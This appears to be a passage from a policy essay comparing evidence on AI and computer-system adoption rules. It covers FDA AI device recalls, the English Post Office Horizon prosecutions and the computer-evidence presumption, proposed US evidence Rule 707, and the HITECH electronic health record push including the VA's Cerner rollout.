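The act also requires state bodies that want to use high-impact AI to give priority to products that have undergone an impact assessment, according to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*. This could give vendors a reason to produce evidence, because the state is a large customer. But the act requires companies only to make an effort to carry out such an assessment, and the ministry is deferring enforcement of the act's regulatory duties for at least a year, as Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reports. The state's preference for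 AI therefore applies for now without much of the pressure to test it.

Korea's priority rule for AI is too recent to have a record of failures. If Korean auditors publish the reasons for purchases and the tests behind them, researchers could compare them with similar purchases made before July 2026. This would be one of the few ways to see how a preference for AI affects testing.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

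The inventories and the VA audit show whether agencies tested a system or recorded a test. Recalls of medical devices can help show whether more testing leads to fewer faults later. Manufacturers give the FDA widely varying amounts of evidence, so researchers can compare devices that had more testing with those that had less.

In 2024 Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues examined 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. For 226 of them (43%), they found no published clinical validation, meaning tests on data from real patients. The manufacturers may have run such tests, because they can give the FDA data that they never publish, but unpublished data is of little use to a hospital deciding whether to buy a device.

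In a study published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025, Branden Lee and colleagues looked for a link between clinical validation and recalls. They found 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024, and 182 recalls involving 60 of them. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls, and loss or delay of a function caused another 44. Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation, and devices without it tended to have more recalls, as one would expect if testing on patients catches faults before sale.

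About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Lee and colleagues took this to suggest that the FDA's review had let through faults that clinical testing might have caught. That is plausible for a diagnostic error that appears as soon as hospitals start using a device. But most of the devices were fairly new. If the FDA authorised a device in early 2024, any recall before the study ended had to fall within the device's first year. Comparing AI devices with older kinds of device, which have had decades to accumulate late recalls, will make AI recalls look unusually early.

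An early recall may even be good news, because a manufacturer that withdraws faulty software after three months has exposed fewer patients than one that takes three years to notice the same fault. Judging whether it is requires knowing how many patients each device had reached by the time of its recall, and the number of months since authorisation is a poor substitute.

Publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, about eight times as many recalls per device as private companies. Lee and colleagues suggested that pressure from investors may lead public companies to launch too early. Public companies also tend to sell more units to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault, and they can afford departments that track complaints. If they also validate their devices less often, comparing devices with and without validation will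 partly mean comparing large firms with small ones.

Many products on the FDA's AI list are whole machines, such as scanners, that contain some AI. If a manufacturer recalls one because a part overheats, it counts as a recalled AI device, even though clinical validation of the image-reading software would not have prevented the recall.

John Lin and colleagues found a similar overall rate in a study published in the same journal a month later. Of 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by 2023, 40 had been recalled, a total of 113 times, mostly for software problems. Almost half the devices' public summaries did not state the design of the study behind them, and only six devices reported results from a randomised trial. At a 6% recall rate, one would expect fewer than one of those six to be recalled whether or not the trials helped, so even a large benefit from randomised trials would be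 hard to detect.

Reports of harm are even more concentrated. Boris Babic and colleagues counted 943 adverse event reports for 823 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. The other devices may be very safe, or their users may not realise that they should report wrong outputs, as seems to have happened at the VA.

The TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head, illustrates how hard it is to attribute harm to AI even when there are many reports. Its manufacturer added AI in 2021. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries before the AI was added and at least 100 afterwards, including at least ten injured patients. Lawsuits allege that the manufacturer set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the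 new technology. The device's current owner says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injuries. The FDA had not confirmed the reports, and more surgeons may have been using the device. The FDA's reports also omit the number of operations before and after the change, which would help to show whether the AI explains the increase.

### Finding faults and having them

A device is recalled only if it has a fault and someone discovers it, so better-tested devices can look worse. Suppose two groups of manufacturers each design 100 devices, and 20 in each group have a serious fault from the start. The first group tests its devices on patients and keeps checking them after sale. The second group does both with little care.

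| | Careful manufacturers | Careless manufacturers |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty designs | 20 | 20 |
| Faults repaired before sale | 10 | 0 |
| Faulty devices sold | 10 | 20 |
| Share of those faults discovered later | 80% | 30% |
| Recalls | 8 | 6 |
| Faulty devices still in use | 2 | 14 |

The careful manufacturers have more recalls but have left far fewer faulty devices in use, so someone who chose the group with the fewest recalls would choose the less careful group.

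Lee and colleagues found the opposite, with more recalls among devices that had no reported validation. The benefit of validation could be larger than the study suggests if manufacturers who validate their devices also look harder for faults afterwards, or smaller if the unvalidated devices had more users. The published figures don't show which bias is greater. They make it reasonable to believe that testing on patients prevents some recalls, but not to estimate how many.

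None of these studies compares a presumption for adoption with a presumption against it, since the FDA placed the burden on the manufacturer of every device counted. They examine the effect of testing, while the VA audit and the federal inventories cover how the burden affects testing and contain almost nothing about harm. Connecting the two means assuming that the testing a rule produces is as good as the testing that prevents recalls. That assumption may not hold, because an agency that fills in a box to meet a deadline may not have done anything comparable to a clinical trial.

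Better records could provide a stronger test. Some federal uses fall just inside the definition of high-impact AI and others just outside it, much as some Kentucky defendants scored 13 points and others 14. If agencies reported errors for both groups, along with the number of decisions the systems affected, a researcher could compare them. The comparison would be less reliable than Kentucky's because officials can choose how to classify a system, while defendants could not choose their scores. An outside reviewer would have to reclassify the systems without knowing the agency's labels.

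Researchers could also use the April 2026 deadline to test whether safeguards reduce errors, because agencies had to add them to systems that were already running. A fall in errors after the deadline among high-impact uses, with no similar fall among other uses, would be good evidence that the safeguards helped. Researchers would need to follow the same system from one inventory to the next, but Brookings found that some agencies don't give their systems a permanent identifier. The inventories also don't record errors.

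## When English courts reversed the burden for computer evidence

English criminal courts have tried both presumptions for computer evidence, while no US agency has published records of the same system under both. Until April 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Since then, courts have presumed that it was, unless someone produces evidence otherwise. In the following years, courts across the UK convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting system.

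Both rules concern whether a court should trust a computer's output, not whether an organisation should adopt the computer, so the Post Office could have installed Horizon under either. The case is therefore more useful for understanding who can produce evidence of a fault in a working system than for understanding decisions to deploy one.

### What section 69 required

Section 69 of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* kept a computer record out of a criminal trial unless the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use of the computer had made the record inaccurate. That party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The same rule applied to a defendant who wanted to use a phone bill to support an alibi.

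A certificate signed by someone responsible for the computer was usually enough to meet this burden. Nobody had to run test transactions or list the system's known faults. In *R v Shephard*, a shoplifting case from the early 1990s, the House of Lords accepted the word of a store detective who knew how the shop's tills worked and said there had been no trouble with them.

### Why Parliament repealed it

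The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, provisionally proposed repealing section 69 without a replacement in 1995 and confirmed the recommendation in 1997 (Christie, 2023). It thought that computers were becoming too complex for anyone to certify fully, and that a party with a printout from a bank, for example, might know nothing about the bank's computer. It also thought that most errors were either obvious or caused by people entering the wrong data, which section 69 did little to catch. The section was also inconsistent, because it covered a printout shown to the court but not the same printout if an expert used it to form an opinion.

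Prosecutors also disliked having to prove the obvious. In a drink-driving case that reached the House of Lords in 1997, the defence objected to a breath-testing machine because its clock was wrong, and the judges had to rule that the clock did not affect the alcohol reading. According to Mason, a barrister who co-edits a textbook on electronic evidence, the Crown Prosecution Service and the Post Office both wanted section 69 repealed.

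In the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, Parliament repealed section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which had required proof that a computer was working properly before its records could be used as evidence. Courts then relied on an old common-law presumption that mechanical instruments were in working order, which the Law Commission took to include computers. The commission recognised that defendants might struggle to produce evidence against a machine if they didn't know how it worked, but said courts might require very little from them. It expected that no court would convict someone merely for failing to produce evidence they had no means of getting.

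Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, argues that the commission was wrong to generalise from breath-testing machines. Such a machine does one job and checks its accuracy against a sample of known strength. Horizon, by contrast, linked thousands of branches to central computers, and its software kept changing. A fault could affect only a few dozen branches, and only in unusual circumstances.

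Ladkin, Littlewood, Thimbleby and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence* that neither section 69 nor the presumption that replaced it reflects how software behaves. Both depend on whether the computer was operating properly, but faulty software can process a million transactions correctly and get the next one wrong.

Accounting software that is nearly always right can still produce poor evidence of theft. Suppose 12,000 branches each produce an account every month, and the software creates a large false shortfall in one account in 10,000, or about 14 a year. If theft causes large shortfalls equally often, an unexplained one is as likely to come from the software as from theft.

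### How the Horizon prosecutions worked

Subpostmasters ran local post offices as independent contractors and had to balance their accounts on Horizon, which Fujitsu built and maintained. If a branch held less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office generally made the subpostmaster repay the difference. Some used their savings. Others declared cash they did not have so that they could open the next day, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

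The Post Office was the supposed victim of these crimes. It also investigated them and brought about 700 of the prosecutions itself. It often charged a subpostmaster with theft and then dropped the charge in return for a guilty plea to false accounting. Other bodies, including the Crown Prosecution Service, brought the rest. (The total of more than 900 includes cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland, which have their own rules of evidence.)

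To rebut the presumption, a defendant needed some evidence that Horizon might have gone wrong in their branch at the relevant time. Fujitsu held the best sources, which were the detailed transaction records and the log of known errors. The Post Office could ask Fujitsu for transaction records, but its contract limited the number of requests. Subpostmasters saw only what Horizon displayed, and helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having problems. A defendant who asked for the logs without identifying a particular fault could expect to be told that the request was a fishing expedition, but it was hard to identify a fault without the logs.

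The Post Office accused Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000. She challenged the computer evidence more thoroughly than most defendants could. Her lawyers hired a computing expert and repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's records, but the judges let her trial go ahead in October 2010 without most of them. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. Shortly before the trial, Fujitsu and Post Office staff had discussed a fault that had corrupted the accounts of about 60 branches, and had noted that news of it could affect court cases, but nobody told the defence. The jury convicted Misra of theft, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

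Subpostmasters eventually obtained the error logs through a civil claim. The claim took 555 claimants and a commercial funder, and legal and funding costs used up about £46 million of the £57.75 million settlement. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that faults in Horizon could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, in April 2021, and legislation quashed most of the others in 2024.

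### How much the presumption caused

The presumption made these prosecutions cheaper because the Post Office did not have to prove in each case that Horizon had worked. This also gave it less reason to ask Fujitsu what had gone wrong. Mason adds that judges often confused the presumption with the separate question of disclosure, and refused requests for records on procedural grounds or because of the cost. If so, the presumption made it harder to find evidence against it, because courts that already assumed the computer was right saw little reason to order a search for faults.

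But the law already had a remedy, because prosecutors, including private ones, had to disclose material that might undermine their case, and a log of accounting faults plainly qualified. The Court of Appeal based its 2021 judgment mainly on the failures of investigation and disclosure. It found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall on Horizon as a real loss that the defendant had to explain. The presumption itself covered only whether the computer was working properly, and if a defendant cast doubt on that, the prosecutor had to prove the record's reliability to the criminal standard.

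Mason accepts that, outside road traffic cases, few reported decisions mention anyone relying on the presumption, although he argues that the prosecutor in Misra's trial did. Courts may have applied it without naming it. Many Horizon defendants also pleaded guilty, so no court examined the computer evidence against them.

The burden could also shift for other reasons. In January 2007 the High Court ruled on the Post Office's claim for about £26,000 against Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire. The judge held that Castleton had to show that his accounts were wrong, because he had signed them. Castleton represented himself, lost, and became liable for costs of about £321,000. Section 69 applied only to criminal cases, so it would not have helped him.

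It is doubtful that section 69 would have prevented the criminal convictions, because Fujitsu's staff went on giving the assurance it required long after its repeal. Their standard witness statements, still in use in 2010, affirmed that the system had been operating properly or that any fault had not affected the records. Since they said this when the law did not require it, they would presumably have signed a certificate under section 69.

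The second reason is an earlier system called Capture, which some branches used in the 1990s, while section 69 was in force. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that there were fewer than 30 Capture cases, and that the program was wrong and relied on corrupted floppy disks (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The Post Office was still opposing the first appeal in June 2026 (Flinders, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, 2026). If the Capture convictions were wrong, section 69 did not prevent them. The smaller number of cases is little evidence that section 69 helped, because fewer branches used Capture, and for less time.

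Section 69 might still have saved some defendants. Somebody at Fujitsu would have had to vouch for Horizon in every contested case, and knowingly signing a false certificate was a crime, so an engineer who had read the error log might have refused. The defence could also have insisted on questioning whoever signed. Non-disclosure seems to have been the more direct cause of the convictions, but the presumption made it easier for courts to overlook the missing evidence.

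### Attempts to change the rule

The government was slow to reconsider. In November 2020, a working group of lawyers and computer scientists sent the Ministry of Justice proposals it had requested. The Institute of Advanced Legal Studies later announced them in *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020). In May 2022, a minister said there were no plans to review the presumption because it applied widely and defendants could rebut it.

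In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice published a call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. Its foreword summed up the courts' presumption about computer evidence as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. The ministry asked how hard the presumption was to rebut and what should replace it. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as accounts from the Post Office's Horizon system or the output of fraud-detection programs. It would exclude text messages, photographs, breathalyser readings and reports of data extracted from phones.

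The ministry's distinction would avoid delaying routine cases, but it is hard to make. Mason objects that the software police use to extract data from phones also has faults. A report that left out half a conversation could mislead a jury as badly as an incorrect account balance.

Hansard records that Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing section 69 back in February 2026, then withdrew that amendment and proposed a narrower one on 10 March. The second amendment would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. If the evidence was reasonably challenged, the court would have had to satisfy itself that it was reliable. This would have avoided the old requirement for a certificate for every till receipt.

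Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who had long campaigned for the subpostmasters, supported the change with examples from a letter the minister had sent him. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany expects systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He observed that criminal courts in those countries still functioned. The examples counter the fear that the change would paralyse the courts, but they do not show that those countries convict fewer innocent people. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, asked how defendants could challenge a system without proper access to it.

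Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too, because the minister, Baroness Levitt, preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. The bill became the Victims and Courts Act 2026 without the amendment.

On 1 May 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, the judges and lawyers who write those rules, approved draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* record concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. The drafts had a modest aim, described in the committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence.

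Those conditions mostly concern information that people enter into computers. If a record depends on such information, the prosecution may have to prove that the information was accurate. In a Horizon case, this could reveal that a clerk had typed £100 instead of £10, but it would not reveal that the software had added up correct entries wrongly.

*The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made in late June, left the part on hearsay unchanged. The presumption therefore survived both the bill and the June rules. Arbuthnot had predicted this in March, complaining that the minister's approach would leave the "absurdity" in place.

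### A proposed American rule for AI evidence

US federal courts have considered placing the burden on the party that offers computer evidence. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert must show that the testimony probably results from reliable methods, reliably applied to sufficient facts. But a police officer might run a photo through facial recognition software and tell the jury the result without knowing how the software works. Rule 702 does not clearly cover this testimony, because the officer is not testifying as an expert.

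Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The version the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) released for comment would have applied Rule 702's tests to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. It exempted simple scientific instruments. The Justice Department, whose prosecutors would often carry the new burden, cast the committee's only vote against publishing it.

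Many of the objections concerned the wording. The American Association for Justice (2026), which represents trial lawyers, argued that "machine-generated" would cover far more than the machine-learning systems that prompted the proposal. Critics also found the exemption for simple instruments vague, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested the phrase "computer-generated conclusions" instead.

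Other commenters saw no problem yet and wanted the committee to wait. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Furman (2026) records these positions in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. The shortage of reported disputes is weak evidence for waiting, because England had few reported disputes about the presumption during the Horizon prosecutions.

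Commenters also disagreed about whether a party should always need an expert to show that an AI system is reliable. The committee's revised draft of May 2026 ordinarily requires one, but lets a court accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, in exceptional circumstances. The draft requires advance notice to the other side and replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence".

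| | Section 69 | English presumption | March 2026 Lords amendment | Revised Rule 707 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act first? | The party relying on the record | The party disputing it | The party disputing it, by making a reasonable challenge | The party offering AI output without an expert |
| What must the party relying on it show? | The computer worked, or its faults did not affect the record | Nothing, until there is evidence of a possible fault | After a challenge, enough to satisfy the court that it is reliable | It probably came from sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied |
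| What if nobody does anything? | The court excludes the record | The court presumes the computer worked | The court may admit the record | The court excludes the output |

Rule 707 would require much better evidence than section 69 did, and a store detective's assurance would not be enough. Under the draft note, courts should ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether the opposing party can get access to it. Developers who wanted police forces to use their software in court would have a reason to allow independent trials and pay for them.

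The narrower wording might not have covered Horizon, however. The draft defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and an accounting program that adds up transactions arguably does none of these. The original phrase covered more software, but a court would still have had to decide that a branch balance was the kind of conclusion that needs an expert.

The committee did not recommend the rule for adoption. It sent its report to the judiciary's standing committee on rules in June 2026. The report included a plan for technology experts to examine the revised draft at the autumn meeting and help decide whether the courts need a rule at all. Any revised version would need another round of public comment.

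### Trusting a system and adopting one

The change in the English presumption cannot explain why the Post Office adopted Horizon, because the Post Office accepted the system in September 1999, when section 69 was still in force. It did so even though trials had exposed unresolved problems with the system's accounting data. Because of the burden under section 69, the contract required Fujitsu's side to supply records that someone could certify under the 1984 Act, but this did not ensure that the accounts were right.

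Horizon also doesn't show how an adopt-or-explain rule would work. Subpostmasters had to use Horizon, and nobody asked them for reasons. A hospital that declines a triage tool before anyone uses it differs from a defendant facing a computer printout, because the hospital can demand a trial of the tool and keep using nurses in the meantime.

The defendants' experience does support one prediction about adoption, that people without access to a system will seldom prove it faulty. Courts expected the defence to produce information that Fujitsu held, the opposite of an information-forcing default. The prosecutions continued for about 15 years, and the judgment that exposed the faults came 20 years after the first branches went live. Doctors or junior officials who had to justify refusing an AI system would face the same difficulty if only the vendor could see its error log.

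An institution can adopt software readily without presuming that its output is right. The Post Office, for instance, could have installed its Horizon accounting system in every branch just as quickly and still given anyone accused of a shortfall the transaction records and the list of known faults.

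## The push to electronic health records in the United States

The US Congress wanted doctors and hospitals to replace paper records with electronic ones. It let them choose their own software, whereas the Post Office chose one computer system for all its branches. Congress paid them to adopt the software soon, and later cut payments to those who had not. An electronic health record holds a patient's notes, test results and prescriptions, and usually lets doctors order drugs and tests on screen. Few of the early systems contained anything now called AI. But nearly every American hospital adopted one within about a decade, and researchers have since had time to count errors and deaths.

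### Payments first, penalties later

Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act in February 2009. It funded a $27 billion incentive programme, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA 2017). From 2011, doctors could collect up to $44,000 over five years from Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people. Hospitals received a base amount of $2 million plus more for each patient discharged, up to a limit. To qualify, doctors and hospitals had to use a certified electronic health record system and meet targets for "meaningful use", such as entering drug orders on a computer for more than 30% of patients taking medication.

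A doctor who started in 2012 could still collect the full $44,000 from Medicare, but one who started in 2014 could collect only $24,000, and those who started later got nothing. In 2015 Medicare began cutting payments to doctors and hospitals that had not met the targets. Doctors lost 1% of their payments at first and 3% by 2017, while hospitals lost part of their annual increase.

HITECH was not an adopt-or-explain rule, because doctors could not normally avoid its penalties by giving reasons for not adopting. They could ask for a hardship exemption, for instance if their practice had no adequate internet connection, but not because they thought the available products were unsafe. The government therefore learned little from those who refused. Adopters had to report how much they used their systems, but not how often the systems went wrong.

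### How far the payments raised adoption

The share of non-federal hospitals with an electronic record rose from 9.4% in 2008 to 83.8% in 2015, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*. The 2008 figure is low because it uses a fairly strict definition of an electronic record, and many hospitals already kept some information on computers. Use among office-based doctors also grew by 61 percentage points between 2008 and 2021, according to *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care*.

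Some of this adoption would have happened anyway. To estimate how much, Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared 4,268 hospitals that could receive the money with 851 that could not, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017), annual growth in adoption rose from 3.2 percentage points to 14.2 among eligible hospitals and from 0.1 to 3.3 among ineligible ones.

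Adoption therefore sped up by about 7.8 points a year more at eligible hospitals than at the others, or 39 points over five years. That is probably the right order of magnitude, but psychiatric hospitals order fewer drugs and scans than general ones and might have been slower to buy such a system anyway.

### What certification tested

The law put some of the burden on vendors, because buyers could claim the money only for certified products. Each vendor had to declare that its software met the government's criteria and then pass tests run by an accredited outside body. The tests covered functions such as sending a prescription or recording an allergy, and the government published the test procedures in advance.

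Starting with the 2014 edition of the criteria, vendors also had to test eight functions on users and report the results, according to *Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination*. A confusing screen can be as dangerous as a faulty calculation if it leads a doctor to pick the wrong dose from a long menu.

In 2015 Raj Ratwani and colleagues examined these reports for 41 of the vendors whose products doctors and hospitals used most to claim payments. Fourteen vendors did not describe how they had designed the product around its users, although certification required them to. Government-backed guidance recommended at least 15 test participants, but 26 vendors used fewer. Only nine included at least 15 people with a clinical background, seven included no doctors, and two used their own employees as participants.

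The number of participants matters because a design flaw that confuses one user in 20 has a 54% chance of confusing at least one person in a group of 15, but only a 23% chance in a group of five. All 41 vendors had received their certificates, so the outside bodies had either missed the gaps or accepted them.

Even a full test would not have required representative users or real clinical scenarios, or covered the changes each hospital makes when it installs a system, according to *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption*. Hospitals also could not easily learn from one another, because many leading vendors restricted publication of the screenshots that researchers needed to show what had gone wrong.

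### Software written to pass the test

One large vendor, eClinicalWorks, allegedly built its product to pass the certification test without a capability the test required. The software was supposed to retrieve the standard code for any drug from a complete database, but according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the company typed only the 16 codes needed for the test into the software. The government also alleged that the software did not always check for drug interactions or reliably record orders for scans. The company and some of its staff settled in 2017 for $155 million, and no court found them liable.

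This kind of cheating works only if the vendor knows the test questions in advance. Testing one code picked at random from a database of 10,000 would have been more rigorous than testing 16 published ones, because software that contained only those 16 would have failed more than 99% of the time.

The problem came to light through a 2015 whistleblower lawsuit, not through the certifying body. Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City, brought the suit and received about $30 million of the settlement. His lawyer told Healthcare Dive that the government had never before held a records vendor accountable for failing to meet the federal standards. Later cases suggest that the trick was not unique. In 2023 another vendor, NextGen, paid $31 million to settle allegations that it had passed using an extra program designed only to run the test scripts. It too settled without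 a finding of liability.

The eClinicalWorks settlement required much of the checking that certification had lacked. For five years an outside organisation had to assess the company's quality controls and report on them twice a year, and the company had to tell customers promptly about safety problems. Customers could also move their data to another vendor without penalty, which made it easier to abandon a bad product.

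### Dangerous prescriptions that got no warning

A simulated test gives a better idea of how the systems worked once hospitals had installed them. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) used results from 2,314 hospitals that took the test at least once between 2009 and 2018. Staff entered made-up patients into the hospital's own system, and a clinician then ordered drugs that would have harmed them. Most of the orders came from real cases in which patients were injured or died. The score was the share of these orders that the system warned about or blocked.

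| Type of dangerous order | Caught in 2009 | Caught in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks, such as allergies and drug interactions | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks, such as laboratory results and age | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's illness | 20.4% | 33.2% |

After nine years and billions of dollars in payments, about a third of the dangerous orders still went through without a warning. Paper gives no warnings at all, so the missed warnings are mostly a lost benefit rather than a harm added by the computers. Warnings also don't always help, since doctors override many of them, as the Boston study of allergy alerts found.

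Hospitals volunteered for the test, and Classen and colleagues think the volunteers were probably more interested in safety than other hospitals. The number taking it also grew from 157 to 1,812, so the averages describe different groups of hospitals. If those that joined later did worse, the early ones may have improved more than the table suggests.

The choice of vendor explained only about 10% of the differences in scores. For each of the nine leading products, at least one hospital got a perfect score, so the software could usually score well if the hospital set it up properly. Similarly, *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* reports that one drug-checking product scored 94% with all its features on. A certificate issued before sale cannot show which features a hospital will switch off.

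This test was free, and most hospitals finished it in two or three hours. It also included harmless orders, so a hospital could not get a good score by setting its system to warn about everything. The government could have paid only hospitals that took the test every year, which would barely have delayed adoption.

### Two children's hospitals

The most alarming result came from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, before HITECH. In October 2002 the hospital switched to computerised ordering over six days. In 2005 Yong Han and colleagues reported on deaths among children transferred there from other hospitals. Before the change, 39 of 1,394 died (2.8%). In the five months afterwards, 36 of 548 died (6.6%), compared with about 15 had the earlier rate continued. After adjusting for how ill the children were, they found that the odds of death had roughly tripled.

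The children's hospital in Seattle installed a system from the same vendor, Cerner, about a year later. Mark Del Beccaro and colleagues reported in 2006 that mortality in its intensive care unit fell from 4.2% in the 13 months before installation to 3.5% in the 13 months after. The fall could easily have been due to chance. The result was also compatible with an increase of up to about 14% in the odds of death, but not with an increase close to the tripling in Pittsburgh.

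| | Pittsburgh | Seattle |
|---|---|---|
| Patients studied | Children transferred from other hospitals | All children in intensive care |
| Period after the change | Five months | 13 months |
| Ready-made sets of intensive care orders | Not available at the start | Built before the start |
| Deaths | Rose from 2.8% to 6.6% | Fell from 4.2% to 3.5%, possibly by chance |

The rollout is a plausible explanation for the difference. In Pittsburgh, staff used to order drugs while an ambulance was on its way, but the new system accepted orders only after the child had arrived and been registered. A routine order that had taken a few seconds by hand could take a minute or two of clicking. At the same time, the hospital moved drugs from the intensive care unit to a central pharmacy, so nurses had to wait for medicines they had once kept within reach. In Seattle, doctors could use a prepared set to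 order the usual treatment for a condition at once.

None of this proves that the rollout caused the deaths, because each hospital compared itself only with its own past, the patients differed, and five months may include an unusually bad winter. But the comparison makes it hard to blame the software alone. A rehearsal with one simulated emergency transfer could have revealed each delay in Pittsburgh, whereas a test of the software's functions might have found nothing wrong.

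### The benefits

Pittsburgh is an exception in the research. The meta-analysis *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* pooled studies of hospitals that moved from paper to computerised ordering. With computerised ordering, the rate of medication errors was 54% lower and the rate of preventable injuries from drugs was 53% lower. The meta-analysis excluded studies on children, but *Intervention Component Analysis (ICA)* describes 15 studies of children's medication errors. Nine of them found a significant fall in errors, and none found a significant rise.

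The evidence on deaths is less clear. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients*, a review of studies from several countries, counted 23 results with significantly lower mortality, 29 with no significant difference and two with higher mortality. This count weights small and large studies equally, and in studies that compare a hospital before and after it adopted electronic records, other changes may have caused some of the improvement. Still, if electronic records often caused deaths, more than two of the 54 results would probably show higher mortality.

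Timing may explain some of the disagreement. A 2018 study by Sunny Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein covered 3,249 American hospitals from 2008 to 2013. At the start, hospitals with more electronic functions had slightly higher death rates than similar hospitals, but their rates fell as the systems matured. This fits a difficult changeover followed by a lasting benefit, which supports both adopting such systems and giving hospitals enough time and staff to get through the changeover safely.

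### The Veterans Affairs replacement

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which later gave its clinicians AI chat tools without the usual safeguards, could not claim HITECH payments because its hospitals are federal. Its staff had already built an electronic record system called VistA. In 2017 the VA decided to replace VistA with the Cerner system that the Defense Department was installing, so that soldiers' records would follow them into veterans' care. It signed a $10 billion contract in 2018. Oracle bought Cerner in 2022.

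The first hospital, in Spokane, Washington, switched over in October 2020. If the destination a doctor there picked from a menu did not match the type of order, the system accepted the order without showing an error and sent it to a hidden list called the unknown queue. The VA Inspector General's *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022) reports that more than 11,000 orders went there by June 2021. VA's clinical reviewers found 149 cases of harm, two of them major. In one, a homeless man at risk of suicide never got his follow-up appointment and later called a crisis line with a razor in his hand.

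The inspectors found no evidence that Cerner had given VA usable information about the queue before the switch, although every version of Cerner's software had the feature. The deputy secretary disputed this, saying that Cerner and VA had developed the queue together and that most unfulfilled orders were due to human error. He also objected that about 77% of the orders were for scans and were not really unfulfilled. The inspectors replied that staff still had to deal with each one. They added that VistA would have rejected an invalid order and alerted the doctor, so on this point the old system was safer.

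VA had started with one hospital, so the fault initially affected only that hospital. If all of its roughly 170 medical centres had switched at once and lost orders at the same rate, nearly two million orders would have gone missing by June 2021. But the staged rollout did not work as it should have, because VA did not make expansion conditional on fixing the fault. Staff reported missing orders four days after the switch, and doctors got an on-screen alert 16 months later. VA then added four more sites between March and June 2022. On one morning that June, the inspectors found 522 orders in the queue.

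In February 2021 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told VA to postpone new sites until it had dealt with all the serious problems its tests had found. *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (Harris 2026), GAO's testimony to Congress, confirms that VA later did this. However, GAO had also reported no open findings of that severity at the sites after Spokane, and the system still performed badly enough there for VA to halt the programme in April 2023. Resolving every known finding does not address problems that the tests miss.

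The first five sites had 360 major incidents, including outages and severe slowdowns, according to MeriTalk (2026). During the pause, VA added only one site, a hospital in North Chicago that it runs jointly with the Defense Department. Problems continued at the hospitals already using the system. The Spokesman-Review reported that in September 2025 VA told doctors and pharmacists not to use a dose-checking tool because they could not tell which of its content was correct.

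VA restarted its rollout in April 2026 with four hospitals in Michigan and reached 13 new sites in six months. The first six sites had taken almost three and a half years. GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, published in November 2026, cites VA officials as saying that the Michigan hospitals were generally meeting their performance targets. VA plans another 26 sites in 2027 and intends to finish by 2031.

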